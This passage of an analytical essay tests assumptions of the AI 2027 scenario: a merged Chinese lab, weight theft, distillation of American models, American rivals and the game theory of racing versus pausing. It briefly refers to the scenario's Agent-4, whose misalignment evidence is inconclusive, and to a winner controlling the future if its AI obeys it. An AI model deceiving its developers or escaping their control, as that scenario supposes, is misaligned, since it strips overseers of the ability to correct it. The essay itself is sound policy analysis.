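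The guarded zone is also easy to replace. OpenBrain trains its models on campuses all over the United States, connected by fiber-optic cables that let them work almost as if they were side by side. DeepCent could do the same. It would be more exposed to the cyberattacks that the President orders after the theft, which fail in the story partly because DeepCent has closed off the zone. But even if the attacks had slowed DeepCent by a third from February on, it would have been only about three months behind in August.

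The merger's starting date matters only because it affects how many chips the project gets. If Beijing had waited until February 2027 and then sent DeepCent every new chip, the project would have received about 3.3 million H100-equivalents by August, or 4% of the world's compute. Adding the chips DeepCent already owned brings the total close to the 5% case in the table. A merger that began much later would help little, because the important research would be over.

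### What if the spies fail?

Without the theft, DeepCent would probably still be about six months behind in August, and OpenBrain could take three months to build a safer model. The theft therefore matters more than the pooling. Unlike any number of chips, it also gives Washington proof that China is competing for the same prize.

Even so, the race could happen without a theft. In 2026 several Chinese companies were only a few months behind the Americans, though they hadn't merged and there was no known theft of an American model's weights. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead, and warned that such figures are uncertain. Both estimates may be too low if American companies are holding back their best models.

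The Chinese companies have also been releasing their own large models. DeepSeek launched V4, its first model with over a trillion parameters, in late April, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026). Alibaba and Xiaomi also have models of that size. Having several companies may help keep the national lag short, because only the best of them has to stay close to the Americans, and Moonshot might do well in a year when DeepSeek does badly.

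This is good evidence that China can stay close without a merger while humans do most of the research. It's weaker evidence about a takeoff like the one in AI 2027, in which AIs do the research and the side with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. A Chinese company that is three months behind in 2026 might quickly fall further behind once AIs take over the research.

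### How much does distillation explain?

One reason for the short lag is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". In a project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models further on the examples. Distillation is attractive because the developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it many times, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters.

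Reuters found this project among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). By 2026 the practice had spread from universities to ordinary industry. Official Chinese documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but don't instruct anyone to distill American models.

The American government considers distillation much more important than that. On 8 September 2026, three security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) from American models since late 2024. They call distillation the core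 of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a lot of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have used GPT-5, so the discrepancy doesn't refute the accusation. But it does make the advisory a poor guide to how much distillation from American models contributed to any one Chinese model.

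China rejected the charge the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

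The two governments had already argued about this in private at talks in Chengdu in July. American officials warned that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who knew about the exchange, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments.

Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have also built products on open Chinese models. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, an American coding tool whose own model turned out to be a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published those weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The comparison is therefore a good reply to the claim that only China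 copies, but a weaker reply to the complaint about broken terms of use.

The main disagreement is about how much distillation matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies disputed this, calling it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Graylin also doubts Washington's explanation, because researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers. That shows China has plenty of talent, but talented teams can still use distillation to save work. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves Chinese labs from building their own data pipelines.

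Nobody has published a test that would settle this, such as training the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models. "One factor among several" fits the known limits of distillation better. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. A student model also can't learn from a teacher model until the teacher is available, so distillation can shorten a lag but can't by itself put the student ahead.

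In AI 2027, distillation could therefore replace some of the theft but probably not all of it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so Chinese companies can't collect its answers. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a weaker version of a model it has had since March. A Chinese company that started copying Agent-3-mini immediately would be at least four months behind, and more like five or six by the time it finished training.

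Distillation doesn't require a merger either. The American agencies accuse six separate companies of it, and say only that the Chinese government was probably aware. A merged lab could save some money by collecting each answer only once.

### Would an American rival do instead?

OpenBrain wants to win "twin arms races", one against China and the other against American companies. In July 2027 its American competitors are about six months behind.

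If China didn't pool its chips, these companies would each have more compute than any Chinese company. In the slowdown ending, the five closest competitors sell OpenBrain about 30% of the world's compute, or about 6% each. That is more than twice the 2.5% that each of the four Chinese companies would have. So OpenBrain would still have serious competition without DeepCent, and its leaders would still worry about losing customers, investors and prestige.

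But OpenBrain could pause for three months and still lead a competitor that was six months behind. The President could also use the Defense Production Act to halt the competitor's project, as he does with all five competitors' projects in the slowdown ending. Washington has already interrupted a real company's business. According to Chang, Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos and Fable models worldwide in June 2026 after the Trump administration imposed export controls. This shows how fast Washington can act, although restricting who can use a finished model is much milder than stopping a company from training the next one.

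No American law applies to DeepCent, so Washington could stop it only through sabotage or a treaty.

Suppose the company two months behind OpenBrain were American. The President could order both companies to slow down, and neither would gain on the other. The officials who feared a catastrophic loss to China would no longer have that fear. But the evidence against Agent-4 would still be inconclusive, and OpenBrain's leaders would still want to build superintelligence first. The rival's nationality therefore explains most of the government's resistance to a pause, but probably less than half of the company's.

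A president with the legal power to stop American companies also might not use it. In AI 2027, the trailing companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down in July 2027, but fail because OpenBrain has the President's support. A purely American race could continue for quite a while if the White House liked the leading company.

The General Secretary could stop DeepCent, and in the story China repeatedly asks for an agreement, so it's a little misleading to treat the lab as unstoppable. The merger in AI 2027 makes a pause look more dangerous, but it should also make an agreement easier, because Beijing would have to restrain only one project and inspectors would have one main site to watch. With four labs, China would be further behind, but the Americans would have more places to check for cheating.

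### Is believing in a race enough to start one?

What OpenBrain's leaders believe about DeepCent's lag is the only assumption ranked as essential, because they base their decision on that belief. If DeepCent were a year behind in September 2027 but they thought it was two months behind, they would reject the safety team's request for the same reason as in the story. If it were two months behind but they thought it was a year, they could shelve Agent-4, which they were already interested in doing, without expecting to lose the lead. The real lag still affects what happens afterwards. If DeepCent were a year behind, it couldn't catch up in the slowdown ending, and its AI would have much less to offer OpenBrain's.

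A secret project makes false beliefs more likely. Americans can download a Chinese company's open model and measure how good it is, but they would have to rely on spies to judge a lab in a guarded zone. Officials who fear the worst could easily overestimate the lab.

Graylin argues that something like this is already happening. In his view, US policymakers have persuaded themselves that whoever gets to AGI first will have a permanent advantage, and AI companies encourage the idea because they want lighter regulation and more public money. He disputes the companies' claim that China won't slow down if America does, pointing out that China regulates AI heavily and spends far less than the United States on AI infrastructure. He also doubts that a lead of a few months would matter much. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and the US military can take over 12 months to approve a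 new model for its most sensitive work, by which time a rival could have caught up.

He thinks Washington treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. For commercial AI he prefers the stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate too. (He allows that the military side may be closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.)

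Some made-up scores show why the choice of game matters. Say that each government values a joint slowdown at 4, a race at 2, slowing down alone at 0 and racing alone at 3. A government should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will. If it thinks the chance is lower, it should race, and the other government will see it racing and do the same. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, only because of what they believed. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each government should race even when it is certain the other will slow down.

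Much of the dispute between Graylin and AI 2027 is about that last number. Graylin thinks that winning alone brings little benefit because rivals will soon copy whatever the winner has. In AI 2027, the winner gets control over the future, at least if its AI obeys it. A defender of AI 2027 could reply that Graylin's examples come from a time when humans did the research. In the scenario, a two-month lead in October 2027 equals more than seven years of ordinary progress, longer than the nuclear monopoly lasted. Graylin's own estimate of the gap, two to three months, also makes the race look more real, since DeepCent is about that far behind.

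The AI Futures Project's actual position has much in common with Graylin's. It writes in *Why America Wins* that it is mainly worried about misalignment and would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on a framework for developing AI. It recommends enforcing the chip sanctions for readers who care more about beating China. In AI 2027, the Americans turn down the treaty. Graylin's objection therefore applies more to the scenario's American politicians, who act on the belief he criticizes, than to the AI Futures Project.

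Anthropic also thinks a close race is dangerous, but it wants to solve the problem with a bigger lead. It warns that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without proper safety work, and governments may be afraid to regulate. It expects this to happen with several separate Chinese labs, so this danger doesn't depend on a merger. The 12-to-24-month lead it hopes for would easily allow a three-month delay.

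In September 2026 the leaders of the American companies backed a slowdown, which the executives in AI 2027 never do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down on Saturday the 12th, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

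The executives asked for a slowdown four days after the government had accused six Chinese companies of copying their models, so a close Chinese competitor evidently doesn't always prevent such requests. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that putting the request into practice would be harder than making it. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks. In November his administration announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne.

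Jing (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* that Chinese companies were pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment while the Americans discussed slowing down. This is weak evidence that they would have used an American pause to take the lead, because putting existing models into more products is different from racing to superintelligence. But if Graylin is right that Chinese companies are only two to three months behind, a three-month American pause could erase the US lead, even though no Chinese labs have merged.
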